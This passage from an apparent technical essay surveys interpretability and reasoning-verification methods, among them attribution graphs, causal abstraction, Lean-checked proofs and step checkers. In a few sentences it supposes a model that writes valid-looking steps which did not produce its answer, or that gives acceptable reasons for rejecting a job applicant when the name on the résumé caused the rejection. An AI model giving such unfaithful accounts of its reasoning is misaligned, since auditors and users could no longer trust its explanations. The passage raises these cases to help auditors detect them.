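Developers can also change the network so that there is less to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses extra training to make attention sparse, so that most attention components have no effect on a given computation. The paper compares ten of the sparse model's graphs, from four kinds of simple task, with graphs from ordinary GPT-2. The sparse model's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended tokens, and 3.4 times fewer attention heads, to account for 90% of the influence. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

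Sparse attention reduces the routes between tokens but leaves the MLPs dense. A network with sparse weights goes further, because training sets most of its connections to zero. In an ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each output depends on all 1,000 inputs. If only one weight in 200 is nonzero, each output depends on an average of five inputs, few enough for a person to list. The missing connections would be real independences within that layer for every prompt, unlike arrows that a program prunes from one prompt's graph. This guarantee applies only to networks trained this way, so an auditor cannot rely on it for a dense model already in use.

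### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders describe a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks up the weights that do the computing. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which detects one direction in the activations and, in response, writes along one other direction.

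A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training pushes it to select as few as possible, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is partly or fully removed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that change the output the most.

This requirement identifies parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. A test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would miss these two, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. This method counts both as necessary because removing only one changes the output.

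Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, far smaller than any current commercial model. The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across the model, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. When run with only the necessary subcomponents, the model predicted text noticeably worse, only about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training.

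Bushnaq and colleagues' method has an advantage over transcoders, which tend to split general features into narrower ones as they get larger. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. By contrast, when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

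Subcomponents can also explain attention, including behaviour spread over several heads. One pair makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing one half of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. Another pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", but often mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

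The researchers then drew attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. One graph shows why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The smallest set of subcomponents they found that would produce this word had six members, which form two clear paths. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by preparing a pronoun. The graph is badly misleading, even though a person could understand it in a few minutes.

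| Subcomponents in the graph | Probability of "her" using only these | Probability after a search for the most damaging mix of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents alone give "her" a higher probability than the complete model's 0.586. But the other subcomponents still matter, because some combinations of them make "her" almost impossible. The six push the model towards "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words. A set that is enough to produce an answer can leave out most of what the model used, and the same could be true of a small sufficient set of written steps.

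The graph of 150 is also incomplete, since the damaging search still lowers the probability. But a search that is too strict can exploit random interference between parts that play no real role, which would make the graph larger than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict the search should be. Their decomposition withstands a short search fairly well, but a search 16 times as long changes the model's output beyond recognition.

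The graph for a similar sentence, about a prince who lost his crown, had 160 subcomponents. Of these, 95 were also among the 150 in the princess graph, in the same positions. An auditor could therefore reuse part of one graph to read another, at least when the sentences differ by only a word or two.

### Influence and function

Even an attribution graph with every relevant node would leave out how the nodes combine. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish attribution graphs from computational graphs. A computational graph gives the function that computes each node's value from its inputs, so a person could use it to calculate the network's output. An attribution graph shows how strongly each node influenced the others on one input, and calculating the output still requires the original model.

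Two different functions can produce arrows with identical weights. Suppose a node has two inputs, both equal to 1. Whether it multiplies them or adds them and subtracts 1, its value is 1. Bushnaq and colleagues measure an input's influence by multiplying its value by the effect of a slight change in it, which gives each arrow a weight of 1 in both cases. If the inputs change to 3 and 2, the first function gives 6 and the second gives 4.

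Measuring the effects of slight changes can also underestimate an influence. If an attention head puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, a slight change in whatever caused this makes almost no difference, but removing the cause altogether might move the attention to a different token.

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do specify a function, since each feature's value is determined by summing its incoming arrows and comparing the total with a threshold. But the function applies only while the attention patterns and error nodes stay at their values for one prompt. Changing Dallas to Oakland in the prompt requires measuring both again. Neither kind of attribution graph is a structural causal model of the network, because such a model needs functions that still hold when its variables change.

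For the pizza problem, an attribution graph might show that features for 32 and 16 both influenced the 48. An auditor would still need to know the function that combines them to predict what the network would do with 32 and 17.

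## When a graph is a true account of the network

To predict what a network would do with 32 and 17, an auditor needs a graph with a function at each node and evidence that the network follows those functions. The theory of causal abstraction defines that evidence. It treats the network as a very large structural causal model and the graph as a small one, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". The graph is a true account of the network if interventions on one have the same effects as matching interventions on the other.

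### Matching interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this theory into a method for testing neural networks. A researcher writes a high-level model, which is a graph with a function for each node. The researcher then chooses a map that assigns each node its own group of neurons and translates the group's activations into a value for the node. Any remaining neurons are assigned to no node. The graph is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a group of neurons, running the network and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the change first and then running the graph.

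Barbiero and colleagues' test for interpretability also compares two routes, but it doesn't require interventions. Interventions matter because a network and a graph can match on every ordinary input and still differ when someone changes an intermediate value.

The graph can have far fewer edges than the network. Suppose one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two numbers. Those neurons may also receive signals from the third number, and their activity may correlate with it. The graph can still omit the edge from the third number to the group if no information about that number reaches the output through the group.

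In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to variables that share neurons. They also showed that many existing methods, including circuit analysis and the activation swaps described earlier, are special cases of the theory.

### Adding three numbers

The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the activations at some location. The researcher then runs it on another input, the base, replaces the activations at the same location with the saved ones, and reads the output. Replacing Texas with California in the Dallas sentence was an experiment of this kind.

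Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. If the location stores a + b, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the base to get 12. If the location stores b + c, the swap brings in 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the 1 from the base to get 13. Both networks give correct sums in normal use, so their outputs differ only after the swap.

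The result also depends on the choice of source. The table gives the output for the base 1, 2, 3.

| What the location stores | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 4, 5, 7 | Source 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source 4, 5, 6, which can't distinguish the three graphs because each number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. The source 4, 5, 7 distinguishes the first graph from the other two, and 4, 6, 8 distinguishes all three. The definition therefore requires a match for every pair of base and source. With three single-digit numbers, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs.

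Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the graph predicts. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the graph abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score means that it does so approximately. Researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of input pairs. The score has to be compared with what a wrong graph would get. If the location stores b + c, a test of the a + b graph on random digits will still succeed 6.7% of the time. In a task with yes-or-no answers, guessing succeeds half the time.

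Real networks often match a graph only in part. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the three-number task to show the problems this causes. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested each layer against five possibilities: it had summed none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. In the 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time and partly matched a tree-shaped graph of the logic. An older type of network was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

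### Variables spread over many neurons

A network may spread a variable across neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose one neuron holds p − q and another holds p + q, so that p is half the sum of their activations. If p is 3 and q is 1, the neurons hold 2 and 4. To change p to 9 and leave q alone, a researcher converts the two activations into p and q, replaces p, and converts back, which gives 8 and 10. The conversion is a rotation combined with a change of scale.

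*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which learns such a rotation from examples. A program adjusts the rotation until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the outputs that the graph predicts, and researchers then measure how often this works on new pairs of inputs. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. The obvious graph for this task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that fitted this graph, but they found a fit after a rotation.

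Searching over maps makes the test more useful but weaker as evidence, because a positive result shows only that some permitted map can make a given location look as if it stores a + b.

### Many graphs that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A", so it isn't obvious which one the network uses.

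The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations that fit the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

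As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

These counts overstate the problem for an auditor in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. The circuit test is also lenient, since a circuit can pass it and still omit much of what the network uses, as the six-part princess graph did. But the 159 mappings passed the stricter test, which uses interventions, and they include two different algorithms.

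Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can each reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of the network that some must produce nearly the same output. A small difference in output doesn't change the model's answer if the top answer leads by a clear margin.

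Whether this matters depends on how different the circuits really are, and the evidence conflicts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models, which are open language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Changing the inputs while keeping the task the same produced different circuits, but they did the same job and were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible if different samples of text lead to equivalent circuits and different methods of analysis do not. The second result is more worrying for an auditor who has to file an explanation with a regulator, because two competent auditors could file different explanations of the same behaviour.

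*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. If this pattern holds more widely, a single explanation will be hardest to find for uncertain answers, which are the ones an auditor most needs to explain.

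### Any algorithm in almost any network

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations with simple maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
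- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- Some pattern of activations in each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The three-number task shows roughly why the theorem is true. If a network stores b + c and its activations differ for every input, a complicated enough map can identify the activation pattern for 1, 2, 3, calculate 1 + 2 and output the result as a coordinate called "a + b". When a researcher changes that coordinate from 3 to 9, the map can convert the coordinates back into a pattern from which the network outputs 12. The swap succeeds every time, even though the map is what computes a + b.

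Sutter and colleagues then trained maps of this kind, using neural networks that can run backwards. They repeated the experiment with pairs of objects and tested three algorithms. With a rotation, the scores for two algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study, but with a non-linear map both fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The earlier conclusion about where the network stored its variables therefore depended on the choice of map. The third algorithm stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, probably because the map was too small.

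The experiments on language models go further than the theorem because some of those models could not do the task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

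The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued similarly about physical systems decades ago, saying that if any mapping is allowed, far too many objects count as running a given program. The usual answer was that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. Sutter and colleagues' result is stronger because their maps meet this requirement, in the sense that every intervention has the predicted effect.

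### Ruling out false accounts

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. During the training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most powerful map scored almost perfectly from the start. However, they could not turn this into a formal argument, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too can supply part of the answer.

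With this restriction, researchers will miss any variable that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have such variables. In their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Thomas Icard, one of the theory's developers, and his coauthors say they know of no example in a large pretrained language model. The restriction also doesn't rule out the 159 mappings in the XOR network, because they didn't need a powerful map.

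Requiring a change of coordinates to be simple may be the wrong restriction. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider a representation in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks only if it keeps the blocks separate. The change can be arbitrarily non-linear within each block.

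An example with two yes-or-no variables shows what goes wrong when a map mixes concepts. Suppose someone replaces the first variable with a new one that is 1 if the original two differ and 0 otherwise. Setting the original first variable to 0 now means copying the second variable into the new one, which is no longer an intervention that sets one variable to a fixed value. The first concept also can't be read without the second. The theorem gives a principled reason to forbid maps that mix concepts, but someone has to know the blocks first. The only experiment so far is small and uses artificial data.

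Researchers can also test a map on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned about particular names instead of a general rule. In Icard's paper, this kind of generalisation is central to explanation. For example, a child who really uses the two-step method to tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way should also manage when the pictures show arrows instead of faces. The paper cites experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

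Requiring a graph to work on new inputs is most useful to an auditor who needs to predict behaviour, but the auditor has to choose the right inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on unseen sentences when the names were familiar, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have shown that they failed on unfamiliar names. The requirement can also lead an auditor to reject a true account. If a network uses a special rule for a few names, a graph of that rule should fail on other names.

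*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and standard statistics found signs of responses to human emotions. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because a trained network that was no better than them would have only a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of outscoring them all. The perfect scores for the mango sentence would fail this check, since random networks also scored 100%. The check rules out explanations that the method would also find in random networks, but it can't choose between two that both fit the trained network better than chance.

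Preferring the simplest explanation would help us choose among them, and Bushnaq and colleagues make simplicity one of the aims of their decomposition. But in the XOR networks this didn't narrow the explanations to one, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that two explanations can be mirror images of each other and so equally simple. A network also may not use the simplest method. Few people, for example, would have proposed Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 as the simplest.

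A simple graph that fits the network almost perfectly can be more useful than a complicated one that fits exactly. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. The simple graph shows this as a mistake in an intermediate step. A graph with an exception built in for that pair would match the network exactly but wouldn't show the exception as a mistake.

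The last reply is to accept several explanations. Physicists do this with two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Icard accepts that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm it can be mapped to, but argues that only some of these algorithms explain anything, depending on what a person wants to know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions their explanation should answer and to report all the explanations that answer them equally well.

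This is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, since any graph that predicts the effects of interventions will do, but it isn't enough for an audit of reasoning. Suppose two graphs of the pizza problem pass the same tests, but in one the 48 comes from adding 32 and 16, and in the other it comes from a memorised answer. An auditor can't accept both, because only the first supports the claim that the model worked out the answer. It is better to look for a swap for which the two graphs predict different results, just as the source 4, 5, 7 separates a + b from b + c. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours richer interventions where a network has several pathways that could each produce the answer, but warns that nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate them.

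### When the output is random

All these tests treat the network's output as a single answer. The 2023 theory by Geiger and colleagues treats networks as deterministic, so it leaves out probability. Sutter and colleagues take the most probable token as the output and leave random models for future work. Interchange intervention accuracy therefore counts a swap as a success whether the predicted token has a probability of 0.99 or is barely more probable than the second most likely token.

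When a program samples its tokens, the graph has to predict the whole distribution. In the pizza example, the model still reaches 48 in 20% of runs after writing 22. Suppose it reaches 38 in the other 80%, and that swapping activations has the same effect as writing 22. A graph that simply adds the first two lines predicts 38. It would pass a test based on the most probable answer but be wrong in 20% of runs. To match the model, the graph would need an extra random node for whether the model detects the mistake.

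Researchers can measure the mismatch with the KL divergence between the two distributions. *CAuSE* (2025), which trains a system to explain classifiers' decisions, uses it to compare the outputs after matching swaps. The network provides all the probabilities for a single next token at once, but for an answer several lines later, researchers have to sample rollouts after every swap. Testing 10,000 swaps with 100 rollouts each would take a million rollouts.

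*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives a definition of causal abstraction general enough to include random models. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) measures how far a high-level model is from a valid abstraction, using a map that also translates the noise.

To explain a particular run, an auditor needs the map for noise. Two systems can have identical probabilities and different counterfactuals, as in the comparison of sampling rules. A graph could correctly predict that the model recovers from a 22 in 20% of runs and still be wrong about which runs those are. An auditor can use the graph to tell whether a given run would have recovered only if the graph's noise corresponds to the random numbers the sampler drew.

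## Following a reasoning process and verifying it

Following a reasoning process means establishing which steps or computations produced the answer. Verifying it means establishing that valid steps support the answer, starting from premises we accept. A graph that passes every test of causal abstraction accurately shows how a network got its answer, even if the network used bad arithmetic. An auditor can succeed at either task and fail at the other, so there are four cases.

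| | Every step is valid | At least one step is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The steps produced the answer | The model writes 32, 16 and 32 + 16 = 48, and uses each line | The model writes 22 for the large pizzas, uses it, and ends at 38 |
| The steps did not produce the answer | The model gets 48 directly from the question, then writes the three correct lines | The model gets 48 directly from the question, then writes 30 + 18 = 48 |

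Three of these four solutions end in the right answer, so an auditor can't tell from the answer alone which case they are looking at. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 involved carrying the 1, which is a valid method but not the one that produced its answer.

The two tasks also need different evidence. Following a model requires experiments that change its text or its activations. A reader can verify a solution without running the model, using only the text, the premises and the rules of inference.

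Whether someone needs to follow a model's reasoning process or only verify its solution depends on their purpose. Verifying the solution is enough to find out how many slices Albert ate. But finding out whether a model treats job applicants fairly requires following its reasoning process, because the model can give valid reasons for a rejection even when the name on the résumé caused it.

### Checked proofs

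Mathematics offers the clearest examples of reasoning that can be verified without being followed. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerns how long it takes to find out whether some assignment of values to n yes-or-no variables makes a logical expression true (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions with three alternatives each, such as "a is true, b is false or d is true". Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm's running time must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any constant multiple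 of n.

Both companies' proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A checking program accepts a Lean file only if every line follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from earlier lines. The check doesn't involve the model's chain of thought, activations or random draws, so the file would pass whether the model had found the algorithm by deduction or by a lucky guess after a million failures.

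A complete record of the search might be too large to follow anyway. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's proof, also checked in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". Even a finished proof can be longer than anyone will read. The mathematician's post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes 1.2 million lines of Lean that an OpenAI model wrote in three weeks. Some of the code was "horrible", but it contained a proof of some very hard theorems. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than four months without a break. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an OpenAI proof in his field is correct because a Lean version reportedly exists, and says he will need time to digest it.

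Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. People still have to do that, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* Szeider did it for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean statement has a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem, but the bound is still below exponential, so it still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The theorem therefore doesn't imply a faster program in practice, even though the proof is correct.

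Comparing statements takes far less work than reading proofs. For one OpenAI release of ten mathematical results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. In Anthropic's case, other instances of the AI models that wrote the Lean proof compared it with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). A second instance of the same model might have the same blind spots, which the Lean program doesn't share.

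### Agreement between rollouts

Similarly, when many rollouts of one model agree, whether by majority or unanimously, this shows only that the model is consistent. In the earlier problem about the binary digits of 66666, a model that always overlooks the leading zero will answer 20 every time instead of the correct 19.

Agreement between rollouts is good evidence of correctness when their errors are independent and lead to different answers. But rollouts share the same weights, training and question wording, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer on 10% of problems and the right answer on the rest. Its rollouts will be unanimous on every problem, but 10% of those unanimous answers will be wrong no matter how many rollouts are sampled, so someone has to check the reasoning steps to find out which ones.

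### What a premise graph adds

Checking a step is easier if the checker knows what the step relies on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) turn a solution into a graph with arrows to each step from its premises. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one were removed. The premises of "32 + 16 = 48" are the two lines above it, while the line about small pizzas relies only on the question.

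These arrows show what justifies a step, which may differ from what caused the model to write it. If a mistake in the first pizza line makes a mistake in the second more likely, a causal graph needs an arrow between them and a premise graph doesn't. (The paper also writes the probability of a chain as if each step depended only on the question and the step just before it. That is false of language models, but the method doesn't rely on it.)

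The main benefit is that a checker can ignore steps the answer doesn't depend on. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each right with probability 0.95, and mistakes are independent. All 20 are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If a premise graph shows that the answer depends on only six of them, those six are all right with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The other 14 may include false starts, remarks and fruitless checks, and a mistake in one of them doesn't affect the argument.

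Real mistakes are not independent. A wrong number spreads to every later step that uses it, and misreading the question may cause errors in several lines. A mistake can also make later ones less likely, as when a model detects a problem and starts again more carefully.

Without independence, a 5% error rate at each step means that anywhere from 0% to 95% of 20-step solutions could be entirely right. The share is 95% if every mistake comes from misreading the question, which makes all 20 steps wrong in the same 5% of problems. It is 0% if mistakes never coincide, because each step then fails in a different 5% of problems, and together these cover every problem. For six steps, the range is 70% to 95%. The figure of 0.36 for 20 steps is exact if 0.95 is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, rather than the overall share of steps that are right, because multiplying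 such conditional probabilities doesn't require independence.

Mistakes also tend to occur together because some problems are harder than others. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, evaluate arithmetic expressions of different lengths. It got 94.8% of the answers right with three operations and 52.8% with ten. If operations succeed independently, the three-operation result implies a success rate of about 98.2% per operation. At that rate, the model would have got 84% of the ten-operation expressions right. Each step is probably more error-prone in longer expressions because they have more brackets to track.

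### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish native errors, which begin in the step itself, from accumulation errors, where a step would be right on its own but at least one of its premises is wrong. When a model incorrectly writes 22 for the large pizzas, that step has a native error, and 22 + 16 = 38 has an accumulation error because it uses the 22.

PARC prompts a language model to list each step's premises. The model then checks the step for calculation errors, given only that step, and checks whether it is consistent with its premises, given only the step and those premises. Finally, a program traces these premise links and marks every otherwise correct step that rests on a wrong one.

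The larger models were good at finding premises. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B found 97.6% of them and GPT-4o found 94.4%, though about one in five of the premises Llama listed was unnecessary. Extra premises do little harm compared with missing ones, which can make a sound step look unsupported. Asking about every pair of steps separately took more computation and made GPT-4o less precise, because the model also listed steps that mattered only indirectly.

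Mukherjee and colleagues then compared PARC with a checker that reads the whole solution so far. The table gives the percentage of steps each model classified correctly in GSM8K solutions that reached a wrong final answer.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
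| Native error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

A checker that reads the whole solution tends to accept the 22 and approve the addition. PARC does much better on such steps but still misses more than two in five of them. It can only trace the consequences of mistakes it has found, so if it misses the error in the 22, it also approves the 38.

PARC also rejects more correct steps. In correct solutions to MATH competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 96.2% of steps when it was given the whole solution and 77.9% when it was given only the premises. A checker given less context rejects more steps, and some of PARC's gain may come from this.

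The reference labels came from another language model, o1-preview. When two of the researchers inspected 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with four of the premise annotations and five of the error annotations. Planted mistakes were easier to detect than natural ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o with premises classified 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions where a model had inserted a mistake, and 65.2% in solutions where the mistake occurred naturally. Tests that use only planted mistakes therefore overstate checkers' accuracy.

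PARC treats every step as either right or wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, present a method called ARES that allows for doubt. It uses an entailment model, which is a language model that estimates the probability that a set of premises supports a claim. ARES starts with the statements in the question and goes through the solution in order. It estimates how well the premises it has kept so far support the next step, and then keeps that step as a premise with the same probability. After many repetitions, a step's score is its average support:

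τₖ = Σ_α Pr(α) × E(claims kept in α, step k)

Here α is one possible selection of earlier claims, and E is the entailment model's estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question supports "2 × 16 = 22" with probability 0.05, and that ARES always keeps the correct line about small pizzas. The next step, 22 + 16 = 38, has support of 0.98 when the 22 is among the premises and 0.02 when it isn't. ARES therefore gives this step a score of 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.07. A checker that assumes all earlier lines are correct would give it 0.98. A later step that doesn't need the 22 keeps its high score, so ARES provides some of the benefit of a premise graph without building one.

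In one of the paper's examples, a solution applies a rule that doesn't exist to derive a symbol called SG, then correctly applies a real rule to SG. A language model that judged the whole chain gave the second step full marks, and ARES gave it zero. On artificial chains of this kind, ARES had an F1 score of 90.3% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 62.8% for the judge. F1 combines how many mistakes a method finds with how many of the steps it flags are really mistakes, and here it is averaged over right and wrong steps. ARES stayed at 89% or above even on chains of 50 steps, where the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

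ARES's advantage nearly disappears on chains that language models wrote in the ordinary way. On one such benchmark, ARES scored 64.0% and the judge 64.3%. On another, ARES scored 70.8%, and a simple check against all earlier steps scored 69.9%. You et al. say that mistakes spread less in these chains and that annotators didn't always mark the affected steps. The 72.1% average in the paper's abstract combines both kinds of benchmark.

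The guarantee in the paper's title covers sampling error. With 265 repetitions, the scores of all ten steps in a chain are within 0.1 of their true averages with 90% probability. But these are averages of the entailment model's outputs, so if that model wrongly rates 2 × 16 = 22 as correct, more repetitions only bring the score closer to the wrong value.

### Translating sentences into logic

A formal logic solver doesn't make subjective judgments of this kind, but it needs the sentences translated into formulas. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step and a solver called Z3 to check it against what the chain has established so far. A step can follow from the earlier formulas, contradict them, or do neither. If it does neither, the language model looks in the question, a source document or common sense for a premise that would make the step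 follow, and the solver checks the step again with that premise added. A language model can also judge whether each premise is acceptable, since the solver doesn't check whether premises are true.

In an example from VeriCoT, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the chain of thought is that Charlie is at most 18. This follows from his birth year only once VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A rule in the source document covers people under 21 who live with a parent, so Charlie qualifies.

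If the chain had stated "at most 15" instead, the solver would find only that the step doesn't follow. Feng and colleagues write that it would report a contradiction, but an age of 14 satisfies both "at most 15" and "at most 18". A person reading the sentence knows that someone born in 2005 turns 18 in 2023, but the formula sets only an upper limit and would allow Charlie to be three. The translation is therefore weaker than the premise a person would have in mind, even though it looks right and lets the correct chain pass.

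The translation problem is larger here than in the Lean proofs. For a Lean proof, people need to compare only the final statement and its definitions with what they meant, because the checker verifies the proof itself. Showing that a model's written steps are valid requires a faithful translation of every sentence. If VeriCoT mistranslates both a false sentence and its premise, the sentence's formula may still follow from the premise's formula. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method proves only that the formulas follow from the premises it found.

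They tested VeriCoT on chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three areas. The last column of the table follows from the paper's other figures.

| Task | Chains that passed | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Questions about biomedical papers (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

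The third column, which the paper calls precision, measures whether the answers are right, not whether the steps are valid. Passing is a strong sign of a right answer on logic puzzles but a very weak one on biomedical questions, where the chains that failed were right almost as often. Most failures occurred because VeriCoT could find no adequate premise for a step, so a failed chain isn't necessarily a bad one.

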